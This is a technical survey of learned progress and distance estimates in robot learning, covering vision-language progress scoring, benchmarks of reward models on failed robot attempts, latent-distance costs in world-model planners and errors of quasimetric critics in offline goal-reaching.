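Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can estimate progress without robot training. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes Generative Value Learning (GVL), which gives Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 frames of a video and asks what percentage of the task is complete in each. When the frames were in order, the answers rose steadily whatever the video showed, so GVL shuffles the frames to make the model examine each one. It keeps the first frame in place because many videos look just as plausible backwards.

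The rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames, where 1 means a perfect match, had a median of 0.12 on 250 tasks with a two-armed robot. The median rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one solved example.

The correlation also separates good attempts from bad ones, since a failed attempt with repeated movements is hard to sort. In six simulated tasks, a threshold on the correlation classified 71% of attempts correctly, against 62% for asking the model directly whether the robot had succeeded.

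On real robots, weighting the demonstrations by GVL's progress estimates changed little overall. Across seven tasks with ten attempts each, the robots scored about 40 successes with the weights and 37.5 without, counting partial credit. The weights helped on four tasks, where the frame correlation was between 0.43 and 0.73. They hurt on opening a drawer and removing gears, where the correlation was below 0.2, because the overhead camera did not show progress clearly.

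Newer and larger models are still biased towards rising scores. Liang and colleagues tested seven commercial models from 2026. When shown the frames in order, the models rarely reported losses of progress and missed most of the losses that happened. They usually caught more when comparing two frames at a time.

### Distance to a photograph

For robot navigation, *VLD* (Visual Learned Distance; Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) trained a network to predict the number of steps from the current camera image to a photograph of the goal. The training data were about 3,000 hours of video: 1,150 of simulated walks through scanned houses, 1,770 of people, mostly walking through cities, and about 29 from robots. The network learns by regression on the recorded number of steps between two images, up to 100 steps (about 25 metres). It also outputs a confidence, so that pairs of images with no clear answer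 count for less.

They compared this objective with three others on unseen houses. They scored each one with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when the predicted distances fall steadily on the way to the goal and 0 when their order is random.

| Training objective | Up to 20 steps away | Up to 50 | Up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with confidence | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Plain squared error | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
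| VIP | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Quasimetric (QRL) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The quasimetric objective was unstable and gave distances that were too short for faraway goals. This is a weak test of quasimetrics in general. The simulated walks came from a program that follows shortest paths, so their step counts were already close to optimal and a quasimetric had little to shorten. QRL also relies on recordings that share states, and two camera images from different videos are almost never the same.

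A network trained only on real walking videos gave nearly the same distance for every image. Its τ was 0.10 on the houses at 20 steps and 0.23 on unseen walking videos at 50 steps. Milikic and colleagues suggest this happened because the walkers were often not heading for any particular goal. Adding the simulated walks to the training data raised τ on the walking videos to 0.69, compared with 0.44 for the simulated walks alone.

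The learned distance is an input to the navigation policy, not its reward. During training in simulation, the policy received the true distance with added errors, and its reward also used the true distance. When Milikic and colleagues replaced the true distance with the network's predictions after training, success fell from 90.2% to 58.7% in one set of houses and from 92.2% to 76.2% in another. The added errors had to resemble the network's own, which are larger when the goal is out of view. When the policy trained with generic noise instead, success fell to 4.9% and 11.5%.

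A method that learned directly from goal images did better in simulation, with 71.6% and 91.1%. On a real wheeled robot, the policy with the learned distance reached its goal in 22 of 25 attempts, compared with 15 for the other method. Most of the gap comes from one of the five routes, where the policy with the learned distance succeeded five times and the other method never did. On the other four routes combined, they succeeded 17 and 15 times.

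### What expert videos leave out

In a video of an expert, progress rises with every frame. The video contains no dropped objects or repeated grasp attempts, so a network can fit the progress labels perfectly by learning that later frames score higher. *Event2Reward* (2026) collects examples of the failures missing from such videos, including a pot that falls behind a stove and stays there and a robot that spends 26.4 seconds on failed attempts to pick up a fork.

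Zhang and colleagues showed that testing on successful videos can be misleading. When they gave their network the position of every frame in the video, instead of only the first frame's, the correlation between its predictions and progress in unseen successful demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But its score for ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

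The labels also depend on the demonstrator's speed. Suppose one person walks from A to B in 8 steps, and another takes the same route but rests for 8 steps in the cell beside the door. In the first video, that cell is at 3/8, or 38% progress. In the second, it is at 19% when the person arrives and 69% when they leave, although the picture is the same. Counting seconds has a similar problem, since a slow robot has more time left than a fast one at the same point in the task. Milikic and colleagues reduce the effect by resampling their videos so that consecutive frames are about 25 centimetres apart. SARM, also in the survey by Liang and colleagues, divides a task into stages and measures progress within each, so a long pause distorts only one stage, as long as the model identifies the stages correctly.

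In some tasks, the same view appears twice. In *TimeRewarder*'s example, a hand reaches towards a drawer 4 steps before the end and withdraws past the same point 1 step before the end. A network given one frame at a time predicts the average, 2.5 steps. Giving it several recent frames would let it distinguish the two moments. GVL has a similar difficulty with wiping and stirring, where the frames have no unique order.

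### Rewound clips and real setbacks

The simplest way to keep a progress model from rewarding failed attempts is to also train it on videos played backwards. *TimeRewarder* does this implicitly, because half of its frame pairs are in reverse order. Removing those pairs sharply reduced performance on two tasks with frequent failed grasps, which the network then counted as partial progress.

*ReWiND* trains its reward model on videos that play up to a random frame and then rewind. If a 100-frame video stops at frame 60 and rewinds 20 frames, the progress target rises to 0.60 and falls back to 0.40. Rewinding a clip of a hand grasping a cup makes the hand appear to let go. Without rewinding, the score for ranking failed and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

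However, real setbacks look different from rewound successes. A dropped cup falls fast and may roll away, while a cup in a rewound clip stays upright as the hand moves back. Other models therefore train on real failures. The training data for *Robometer* contain more than a million recordings, including failed and clumsy attempts. In the published examples, predicted progress drops sharply after a spill, levels off when the robot stalls, and stays low when the robot does the wrong task.

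Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, including failures. Annotators marked when each part of the task was achieved or lost. Each model predicted, at one frame per second, whether progress had risen or fallen. The table shows how many real losses each model detected, how many of its reported losses were real, and how many real gains it detected.

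| Model | Losses caught | Reported losses that were real | Gains recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 26% | 18% | 87% |
| RynnValue, smaller version | 51% | 15% | 68% |
| RoboReward | 4% | 21% | 26% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, smaller version, one camera | 52% | 16% | 59% |
| The same with several cameras | 57% | 22% | 73% |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42% | 17% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames at a time | 36% | 33% | 92% |
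| GPT-6.1 Sol, frames in order | 24% | 74% | 60% |

No model detected losses reliably. The published scores imply that only about one in ten of these changes was a loss, so if a model guessed at random, about 10% of the losses it reported would be real. Most of the specialised models did only slightly better. Always answering "rising" would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the most accurate model.

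Commercial models detected dropped objects more readily than objects placed in the wrong spot, since a careful placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. Five of nine models lowered their scores when it fell, and two ended with higher scores than before.

The same models were much better at judging whole attempts. The best of them gave the most complete attempt the highest final score in at least three quarters of the tasks, while a random choice picked it in less than half. RoboReward, which detected almost no losses, was among the best at identifying completed attempts. Such a model can select training data, but its score at each moment is a poor reward for a robot that is still making mistakes.

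Good policy results do not prove that a learned reward is accurate, because they also depend on the learning algorithm, the starting policy and the success signal. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a fixed learned reward increased both successes and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

Camera placement adds errors that better training labels cannot fix. More than a third of the single views in the benchmark did not show enough to judge the task fully, and nearly every model was less accurate on those views. None of the tested models could report that it lacked the evidence. When a view showed nothing of the task, most models that compared two frames still reported progress. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar failure on a successful demonstration of two arms scrubbing a plate, probably in part because the sponge was partly hidden. Extra cameras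 helped the models that accept each view separately, which did better with a poor main view plus two other cameras than with a good view alone.

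## Step distances compared with visual similarity in world-model planners

Progress models score recorded video, whereas a planner with a world model scores imagined rollouts, usually by the latent distance between the end of each rollout and the goal image. If this distance reflects visual similarity instead of the number of steps remaining, it can mislead the planner even when every prediction is right.

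In 2026, several studies tested this by keeping a trained world model fixed and changing only the cost function. Most used LeWorldModel (LeWM), which learns to predict the latent state of the next image. Its training also pushes the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution to stop the encoder from mapping every image to the same vector.

### What a similarity cost rewards

The simplest cost compares the predicted image with the goal image pixel by pixel. As You and colleagues note, large objects such as the robot arm dominate this comparison. Suppose the arm covers 400 pixels, a block covers 20, and both are out of place. Each object creates differences at both its predicted and goal positions, so the arm accounts for about 800 differing pixels and the block for 40. A plan that puts the arm in its goal pose and ignores the block removes 95% of the difference, whereas one that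 pushes the block to its target but leaves the arm elsewhere removes 5%.

Comparing latent states does not reliably solve this, because learning to predict well does not determine which states end up close together. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* proves this for Euclidean distance. Suppose the latent state is the agent's horizontal and vertical position. Multiplying the horizontal coordinate by 10 leaves the world model equally accurate if the predictor changes to match, but a goal 1 unit to the right is now at distance 10, farther than a goal 2 units up. LeWM rules out this stretching by pushing latent states towards a standard normal distribution, which fixes their spread in every direction. However, *Time-to-Goal* (Yu and Ye, 2026) points out that nothing in LeWM's training requires states that are closer in time to have a smaller distance.

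LEXA provided an early comparison of the two kinds of reward, although it trains a policy inside its world model instead of planning. The table shows its success rates in percent with each.

| Goal | Cosine similarity | Step distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with several objects | 6.0 | 37.5 |
| Two blocks and two bins | 45.8 | 69.4 |
| Body poses, four-legged robot | 56.1 | 31.4 |
| Body poses, two-legged walker | 73.1 | 36.7 |

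*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* attributes the split to what the robot controls directly. An arm can reach its goal pose in a few steps, so a step distance gives little weight to the arm and a lot to the objects. Cosine similarity rewards matching the arm's pose, which is easy, and the resulting policies ignore the objects. When the goal is a body pose, only the robot has to move, so similarity works well as a reward and the agent does not have to learn a distance.

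### Where latent distance stops rising

Singh measured the problem in TwoRoom, a maze seen from above in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door. He encoded images of recorded positions and compared latent distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs. Positions less than 20 units apart had an average latent distance of 15.9. The average rose to 20.0 at 60 to 80 units, levelled off at about 20.6 beyond 80, and fell to 19.9 beyond 150. The decline starts at about 120 units and is only a few percent, but it means that moving away from the goal can lower the cost. The official LeWM weights had the same problem.

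Yu and Ye's analysis suggests why the curve flattens. The average squared distance between a state and a later goal is the combined spread of the two sets of vectors minus twice their covariance. As the time between the states grows, the covariance levels off, and so does the distance. LeWM's latent states have 192 coordinates. If each has a variance of 1, two unrelated vectors are roughly √(2 × 192) = 19.6 apart, which is close to Singh's average distance of 19.7 for positions 40 to 60 units apart. From 40 units on, latent distance shows that the dot is not near the goal but gives little information about how far away it is.

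The planner's failures match this curve. It reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. Of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they started.

You and colleagues found the same failure in their own LeWM. They placed the dot at every possible position and computed the latent distance to a fixed goal. This distance was low around the goal, as it should be, but also in false basins far away, where the planner got stuck. In three failures, the dot stopped 83 to 109 pixels from the goal, at positions with latent distances in the lowest 5%, 30% and 3%. In one example, latent distance ranked positions well if they were within 12 pixels of the goal, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but over the whole maze the correlation was −0.17.

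The latent states do contain the missing information. Singh fitted a linear map that recovered the dot's position from them with an average error of 1.7 units. Poor prediction was not the cause either. When the model predicted 75 steps ahead, three times the planner's horizon, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

### Replacing only the cost

Singh then tried two other costs with the same world model. The first decodes the position from each latent state and measures the straight-line distance between positions. The second is a small network that learns to predict how many frames separate two images from the same recording. The table shows success rates in percent over 50 goals, with a planner that looks 25 steps ahead.

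| World model and distance to the goal | Latent distance | Decoded position | Learned step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's model, 25 steps | 94 | 92 | 98 |
| Singh's model, 100 steps | 26 | 88 | 98 |
| Original authors' weights, 100 steps | 14 | 70 | 34 |

With the learned cost, Singh's model reached distant goals as often as near ones. When Singh cut the limit from 150 steps to 50, the model succeeded 92% of the time with the learned cost and 20% of the time with latent distance.

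Singh attributes the improvement from 88% to 98% to the learned cost being 24% higher for crossing the wall, a penalty the decoded-position cost lacks. But the difference is only five goals out of 50, which could be chance. Most of the gain, from 26% to 88%, came from the decoded-position cost, which ignores the wall but keeps rising with distance. At least in this maze, the flat cost curve hurt planning more than mistaking nearby states for reachable ones did.

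Across four trained versions of the model, success on distant goals fell from 80% to 66%, 26% and 14% as the rank correlation between latent and true distance fell from 0.87 to 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42. Singh also writes that success was higher when prediction was less accurate, but the figures only partly support this. The least accurate predictor planned best, but the most accurate one planned better than the original weights.

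All of this comes from one author, one simple environment and one training run per model, and several training settings differed between the four versions at once. Yu and Ye's method, Time-to-Goal, tests the idea on four tasks. It keeps LeWM frozen and trains a small network f on triples from the same recording: an anchor state, a near state k steps later, and a far state another Δ steps after that. The learned distance d is the Euclidean distance between the outputs of f, times a learned scale, and the loss for each triple is

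max(0, m + d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far)).

With the margin m set to 1, distances of 4 to the near state and 4.5 to the far state give a loss of 0.5, and the loss is zero once the gap is at least 1. This teaches the network the order of states but not the number of steps between them.

The table shows success rates in percent. The last column is H-JEPA, a hierarchy of world models in which the upper levels predict over longer intervals and set subgoals for the lower ones.

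| Task | Latent distance | Time-to-Goal, whole rollout | Time-to-Goal, end of rollout | H-JEPA, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 18.0 | 48.3 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| Four rooms | 40.7 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 96.0 |
| Moving a cube | 32.0 | 4.0 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 40.0 | 42.0 | 51.3 | 45.3 (two levels) |

Scoring the end of the rollout raised average success from 32.7% to 63.0%. The three-level hierarchy averaged 61.7% at best. It was clearly better in both mazes, but it succeeded only 17.3% of the time at pushing the block, where two levels did better. The learned distance adds 0.18 million parameters to the model, compared with 21.6 million for the three-level hierarchy.

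The maze results also show that a longer rollout is not enough to make latent distance work well. The planner looked 115 steps ahead, farther than the goals, and still succeeded in only 18% and 41% of attempts. The cube result is harder to interpret because Yu and Ye also halved the planner's horizon for that task.

The two ways of using the learned distance differed most on the cube task, where averaging it over the whole rollout gave 4.0% success and using only the final state gave 63.3%. With the shortened horizon, a rollout contains only two predicted states, so the gap came from including a single intermediate state. Yu and Ye suggest that the gripper has to approach the cube and prepare its grasp, and that the learned distance to the goal is still large in these states. Adding them to the cost favours plans that have smaller distances early on but never complete the grasp.

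An exact step distance would not have this problem. Bringing the gripper to the cube shortens the remaining task, so the distance would fall during the approach, and no other plan could lower it faster. The collapse suggests that the learned distance barely falls during the approach. In the mazes, the learned distance was also far from exact for distant goals. Given two states five steps apart, both 90 to 115 steps from the goal, it was lower for the closer one 68% of the time in the ant maze and 62% in the four rooms. Latent distance was lower for the closer one 53% and 50% of the time, about the same as guessing.

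Both learned costs are symmetric. Singh's network outputs the same distance whichever state comes first, and Euclidean distance between vectors is always symmetric. Symmetry does no harm in a maze where the agent can retrace every move, so the results do not test one-way dynamics such as the ledge, where a symmetric distance can leave an agent at the bottom.

### Similarity in short hops

You and colleagues fixed the cost without learning anything new. They reasoned that latent distance is accurate between neighbouring states, so a long distance should be a sum of short ones:

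1. Encode 5,000 recorded images.
2. Connect two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and use their latent distance as the length of the connection.
3. Attach the predicted final state and the goal to their four nearest images.
4. Use the length of the shortest path between them as the cost.

If the final state and the goal are neighbours, the cost is just the latent distance between them. The graph doesn't record step counts or which image followed which, so it measures similarity along a chain of states the agent has seen.

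On the most distant goals, the graph raised success from 27% to 95% in TwoRoom, from 81% to 100% in Reacher (moving a two-jointed arm to a target pose), from 35% to 51% at moving a cube, and from 13% to 28% at pushing a T-shaped block. The tests used 300 start-goal pairs per task, each tried three times. Searching four times as many candidates with plain latent distance raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points.

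The gain could have come instead from penalising predictions that resemble nothing in the data, because the graph adds the distance from the predicted state to the nearest recorded images. To check this, You et al. kept the penalty but replaced the shortest paths with straight lines between the same images. This version reached 41% on the most distant goals in TwoRoom, and elsewhere it did slightly better or slightly worse than latent distance. Most of the improvement therefore came from the shortest paths.

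All the test goals came from recordings used to train the world model, though not from those used to build the graph, so the results don't show how well the method works in unfamiliar places.

### Planning with perfect predictions

To test whether a better cost only compensates for a poor world model, You and colleagues replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, which carried out every candidate plan exactly. The table compares success rates in percent on 100 start-goal pairs.

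| Task and steps to the goal | Latent distance, learned predictions | Latent distance, exact predictions | Graph, learned predictions | Graph, exact predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 |
| Cube, 100 | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 |
| T-shaped block, 50 | 43 | 58 | 61 | 84 |
| T-shaped block, 100 | 14 | 13 | 28 | 36 |

In TwoRoom, exact predictions did not help latent distance, so its failures there were due to the cost function. On the cube and the T-shaped block, both the predictions and the cost function matter. Exact predictions raised the graph's success rate on distant cube goals by 24 percentage points, but a quarter of the attempts still failed.

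*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports a similar test on 16 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. The planner used the real simulator as its predictor, looked five steps ahead, and minimized the true distance of the hand and the objects from their target positions. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. Because the simulator and the distances were exact, neither the encoder nor the predictor could have caused the failures. A learned world model reached 40% on the same distant targets.

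A good plan often has to move away from the target first. A gripper may have to go around an object before it can grasp it, and an agent may have to walk away from its goal to reach the door that leads there. A cost based on closeness to the target penalises these detours unless the rollout is long enough to include their end.

They also measured how far ahead such a cost is useful. At points along an expert's demonstration, they counted how many of 100 random action sequences the cost ranked above the expert's next five actions. With five-step rollouts, the ranking was reliable for targets five to ten steps away, depending on the encoder, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger was more accurate but did not extend this range. In a drawer-closing task with the target twenty steps away, about three quarters of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. When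 the rollout was as long as the distance to the target, none did.

Two changes improved actual control. With an image of the finished task as the goal and five-step rollouts, the arm succeeded in 30% of attempts. Planning 30 steps ahead raised success to 47% with the same amount of computation. Giving the planner a new target every few steps, always five steps ahead, raised it to 76%, but these targets came from an expert's demonstration of the same episode, so visual similarity worked well when the route was already known.

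Alrasheed and colleagues conclude that short rollouts need either nearby targets or a cost that measures progress. They compared cosine, Euclidean and true-position distances, none of which counts steps. In TwoRoom, using the graph as a progress cost let a planner with exact predictions reach every goal 75 steps away while looking 25 steps ahead, without subgoals or longer rollouts.

### Errors on imagined states

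A learned cost can be less accurate on states predicted by the world model than on real ones, a weakness that plain latent distance shares only in part. Singh trained the step-count network on real images, but during planning it has to score predicted states. With his own world model, the network's average error barely rose, from 12.5 frames on real pairs to 12.9 when one state was predicted. With the original authors' weights, whose predictor was less accurate, the error rose from 10.4 to 18.0 frames.

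Training the network on imagined states as well reduced that increase to 11%, with an error of 8.2 frames. The planner still reached only 34% of distant goals, compared with 70% when it used the simpler decoded-position cost. Singh attributes the gap to small neural networks behaving unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, while a linear map degrades gradually.

Average error cannot fully explain the result, because 8.2 frames is lower than the 12.9 of the network that reached 98%. The extra training data contained states imagined under recorded actions. A planner tries hundreds of other action sequences and keeps the ones with the lowest cost, so it tends to select states whose distance the network underestimates. A few such states among the candidates could be enough to ruin a plan while hardly changing the average error.

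*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* gives further evidence that how well a cost works depends on the world model and the search. Its critic is a metric residual network, which can represent distances that differ by direction, and is trained with temporal-difference learning on frozen latent states. The table shows success rates in percent for a search that tests 9,000 candidate plans, using two latent world models, LeWM and PLDM.

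| Task | LeWM, latent distance | LeWM, critic | PLDM, latent distance | PLDM, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | 13 | 73 | 52 | 49 |
| Cube, 100 steps | 58 | 78 | 59 | 69 |
| Reacher, strict tolerance | 80 | 63 | 80 | 56 |

On the cube task, doing nothing succeeds in 45% of cases, so the critic's gains there are larger than they look. In TwoRoom, the critic helped a lot with LeWM but not at all with PLDM. A second planner, RP1, a small network that learns to revise a single plan, used the same kind of critic. It needed 9 rollouts instead of 9,000, and reached 99% of the distant TwoRoom goals with LeWM and 94% with PLDM. The broad search may have failed with PLDM because it tests so many plans that some look good only because of an error in the model or the critic.

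RP1 also exploited model errors. On the cube task, LeWM sometimes predicted that a gripper that had missed the cube would still carry it. No cost function can correct this, because the predicted final state looks like the goal. Training the world model on recordings of the planner's own attempts reduced these false grasps. Success on cube goals 25 steps away rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWM and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM, whose predictions had more room to improve.

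### Where similarity remains the better cost

The critic made the broad search worse at Reacher, where the arm has to match a pose to within 0.05 radians and every goal is 25 steps away, the full length of the planning horizon. Latent distance is most accurate near the goal, where a step count is coarse. A pose that succeeds and one that narrowly misses may both be less than one step from the target. However, You et al. found that a path-based cost beat plain latent distance on a similar Reacher task with goals 100 steps away.

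*Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trains LeWM together with a directed step-count cost, and also trains that cost on rollouts like the planner's so that it stays accurate on imagined states. On recordings of the T-shaped block, the learned cost had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the number of steps between two images, compared with 0.65 for LeWM's latent distance. Bai and Xiong still planned with latent distance on the object-handling tasks, the T-shaped block and the cube, and used the learned cost only for navigation and reaching. A cost that orders the states of successful demonstrations almost perfectly can still be a poor guide to the states a planner imagines, most of which are not on the way to success.

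The step-count training helped indirectly on these tasks by changing the encoder. Planning with latent distance in the new latent space raised success on the cube by 14.2 points. In TwoRoom, the learned cost itself raised success from 97.4% to 100%, though the high baseline left little room to show an advantage. In Bai and Xiong's ablations, the directed form of the cost contributed to their method's performance. TwoRoom and Reacher, where the planner used that cost, are mostly reversible, so they provide little evidence about one-way moves.

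Contact also limits the graph. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the second can lift it. If the encoder places the two states next to each other, the graph's path between them is short, even if getting from one to the other takes many steps. You et al. add that contact creates moves the agent cannot undo, which their undirected graph cannot represent.

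Some of the relevant detail may be hard to extract from the latent state. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) tested how precisely a linear map could recover the position of a robot's hand. For LeWM on a cube-stacking task, the median error was 3.2 cm, while success requires the hand to be within 2 cm of its goal position. Three pretrained image encoders had errors between 2.1 and 4.0 cm. Unlike the flat curve in TwoRoom, this failure affects states right next to the goal. A step distance computed from the same latent states may have the same problem.

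To address this, Hara and Suzuki trained the world model to predict the quantities that decide success, and still planned with latent distance. Supervising the hand position reduced the error to 0.14 cm, but on its own it did not improve stacking success, which went from 30.1% to 28.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. Supervising both the hand and the object raised success to 35.2%. Hara and Suzuki point out that their training does not control how strongly a difference in these quantities affects the latent distance, so a more precise readout may not lead to better plans.

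## Missing data, false short cuts and ambiguous observations

An agent that minimises a learned distance tends to choose an option whose distance the network underestimates, whether it is selecting from hundreds of plans, comparing actions, choosing a subgoal or searching a graph. Suppose 100 states all lie 40 steps from the goal, and the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 steps. The estimates average about 40, but the lowest is typically about 15, so the agent heads for the state with the largest underestimate.

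### How one error spreads

In a quasimetric network, an underestimate also lowers the estimates around it. Suppose places X and Y are 40 steps apart, but the network estimates the distance as 2. The agent starts 3 steps before X, and its goal is 5 steps beyond Y. The trip takes 3 + 40 + 5 = 48 steps, but the triangle inequality limits the estimate to 3 + 2 + 5 = 10, even if the recordings contain the whole trip.

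A false short cut between two cells can also distort the estimates for other pairs. Suppose X and Y are the two ends of a corridor of 41 cells, and the network treats a jump from X to Y as 2 steps. For a trip of k steps towards Y, its estimate can then be at most 42 − k, the length of the false route that goes back to X, jumps to Y and returns from there. Every trip towards Y of more than 21 steps therefore gets too low an estimate. These make up 190 of the 820 possible trips in this direction, and among them longer trips get lower estimates. A trip of 22 steps gets at most 20, and a trip of 40 steps gets 2.

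An agent 15 cells from X whose goal is Y has 25 steps to go. The false route through X appears to take only 15 + 2 = 17 steps, so the agent turns round and heads for X. At X the estimated distance to Y is 2 and every move raises it, so the agent stays there.

Overestimates do less harm. If a quasimetric network gets each single step in the corridor right, it cannot estimate the distance from X to Y as 60, because the 40 steps between them limit it to 40. Accurate long distances can also correct a false short cut. If the network keeps its estimate for the whole trip at 48, the distance from X to Y has to be at least 48 − 3 − 5 = 40. This conflicts with the false estimate of 2, so training has to give up either the 2 or the 48. Which one it gives up depends on how strongly the loss and the data support each.

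*Search on the Replay Buffer* addressed this problem in 2019. Its agent arranged recorded states in a graph, with predicted step counts as edge lengths, and followed the shortest path to the goal. A shortest-path search uses any false short cut, so the method dropped all edges longer than a cut-off, because the network was reliable only over short distances. It also trained several networks and combined their predictions, for instance by taking the largest. In the example with 100 states, taking the largest of three independent estimates raises the lowest result from about 15 to about 31.

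A cut-off removes unreliable long estimates but not a false estimate of 2. An ensemble can detect that error, but only if its networks do not all make the same mistake.

Current methods build similar caution into training. Zemtsov and colleagues train two critics and learn from the lower of the two values. The comparison in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes CGCIVL, whose training objective keeps values low to counter overestimation when an agent combines trajectories. MQE takes its waypoints from the trajectory it is training on, so it never joins two states based only on a guess.

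Most offline methods also reward the policy for staying close to the recorded actions, and the right weight for this reward varies widely. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.003 for an ant with noisy exploration data and to 3 for some tasks in which a robot arm handles objects using camera images. A large weight makes the policy copy the detours in the data, and a small one lets it exploit the critic's errors.

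They also drew maps of the distances that six methods learned in a large ant maze from exploration data, which makes the errors visible:

| Method | Learned distances to the goal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | many artefacts | 0.0% |
| Contrastive RL | many artefacts | 0.3% |
| GCIQL | similar to straight-line distance, low only near the goal | 0.4% |
| CMD | similar to straight-line distance | 0.8% |
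| TMD | minor artefacts | 0.9% |
| MQE | follow the maze | 67.7% |

TMD's distance map looked nearly right, but its agent almost always failed. Either a few artefacts in the map are enough to trap an agent, or something other than the distances caused the failures.

### Places that look the same

The encoder may give X and Y the same latent state, for example because two corridors look identical on camera. Every quasimetric puts a vector at distance 0 from itself, so the estimated distance between X and Y is 0 in both directions, and the estimate for the 48-step trip falls to 3 + 0 + 5 = 8 steps. Training that pushes random states apart cannot separate X and Y, because they share one vector. An ensemble cannot help either if all its networks receive the same image.

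The distance a method learns for the shared image depends on how it combines the recordings. Suppose half of the recordings that contain the image come from X, 45 steps from the goal, and half from Y, 5 steps from it. Regression gives 25 steps. A contrastive critic with γ = 0.99 averages the discounted chances of arrival, 0.64 and 0.95, which corresponds to 23 steps. QRL uses the shortest chain of recorded transitions and gives 5 steps, which is correct at Y but 40 steps too low at X.

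QRL's error also stops the agent from leaving X. Even if the next cell on the way to Y looks distinctive, its estimate cannot exceed 6, because the learned distances imply that the agent could step back to X and continue as if from Y. The estimate at X is 5, so the agent returns to X.

Memory can help an agent distinguish places that look the same in a single image. An agent that keeps its last ten images can tell two identical corridors apart as long as one of those images shows a distinctive entrance. In a corridor of 15 cells, it can no longer do so from the tenth cell on. Memory does not resolve an ambiguous goal, though, because a photograph of the goal comes without a history. If the photograph shows one of two identical corridors, the agent cannot use any distance to work out which one the person meant.

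OGBench, the benchmark behind most of the offline results in the previous sections, largely avoids this difficulty. According to *OGBench* (2024), its image-based ant mazes have a coloured floor, so the agent can work out its position from the current image without remembering its route. With the coloured floor, using images does not always lower success rates. When Zheng and colleagues trained on short trips through the giant ant maze, CMD succeeded in 22.3% of attempts from images and 2.0% from exact positions and joint angles, while MQE succeeded in 26.9% from images and 35.1% from exact positions and joint angles. These scores are little evidence of how the methods would perform in a building with identical corridors.

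### Far away or never seen

Two states that no trajectory connects may be far apart, unreachable from each other, or neighbours that no recorded agent happened to move between. An open doorway that nobody used and a solid wall in the same place produce the same recordings, so no method can tell them apart from the data alone.

Each method fills the gap in its own way:

- Plain regression never trains on such a pair, so the network can output any distance.
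- Adding a fixed label, as Shah and colleagues did with 50 steps, treats every unconnected pair as far apart.
- Contrastive training pushes the score of such a pair down whenever it appears as a negative example, and the correct distance under the recorded behaviour is infinite.
- QRL pushes the two states apart unless a chain of recorded transitions joins them. If the only connecting route lacks one transition, there is no upper limit.

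In practice, networks also generalise from nearby states, so they may correctly predict that the unused doorway is passable or wrongly predict a passage through the wall. An online agent can test the prediction by walking up to the wall, but an offline agent has to act on it without checking.

The theorems behind these methods mostly assume the problem away. The guarantees for TMD and MQE, for example, hold only if the data cover every state and action. OGBench shows what happens when coverage is worse, because it offers several kinds of data for the same maze:

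- *Navigate* data contain long trips to random goals, recorded from a skilled but noisy policy.
- *Stitch* data contain trips of about 4 metres, so the learner has to combine several of them to reach a distant goal.
- *Explore* data come from very noisy movement that wanders around the maze and rarely goes anywhere directly.

In the teleporter mazes, black holes send the agent to a random exit, and one exit is a dead end. The giant mazes test distance. Episodes there can last 1,000 steps for a point or an ant and 4,000 for a humanoid, according to *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

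The effect of trajectory length is easiest to isolate in the giant maze for a point-like agent, because the navigate and stitch data both contain a million steps. The navigate data consist of 500 trajectories of 2,000 steps, and the stitch data of 5,000 trajectories of 200 steps. With the shorter trajectories, success fell from 68% to 50% for QRL, from 27% to 0% for contrastive RL, and from 46% to 0% for the hierarchical method that Park, Ghosh and colleagues introduced in *HIQL* (2023).

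An obvious explanation for contrastive RL's failure is that each positive example comes from a single trajectory and spans at most 200 steps. HIQL uses temporal differences, which can in principle carry information from one trajectory to another, but they did not do so over this distance. QRL depends least on trajectory length because it trains on single transitions.

Noise in the recorded actions can be useful. In one test in *OGBench*, success fell from 99% to 6% when the data contained no action noise. An expert that always does the same thing in the same situation provides no evidence about the alternatives, so a critic has to estimate their outcomes without data. Zemtsov and colleagues warn that their method can confidently rank actions in the wrong order when the data do not cover the behaviour a task needs, and that it has no uncertainty estimate to reveal this.

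### Goals hundreds of steps away

Even with good data, a discounted value gives very little information about which step to take towards a distant goal. With γ = 0.99, the value is 0.3660 at 100 steps from the goal and 0.3624 at 101 steps, a difference of 0.0037. If a critic's estimates for these two states had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, it would rank them in the wrong order about 40% of the time.

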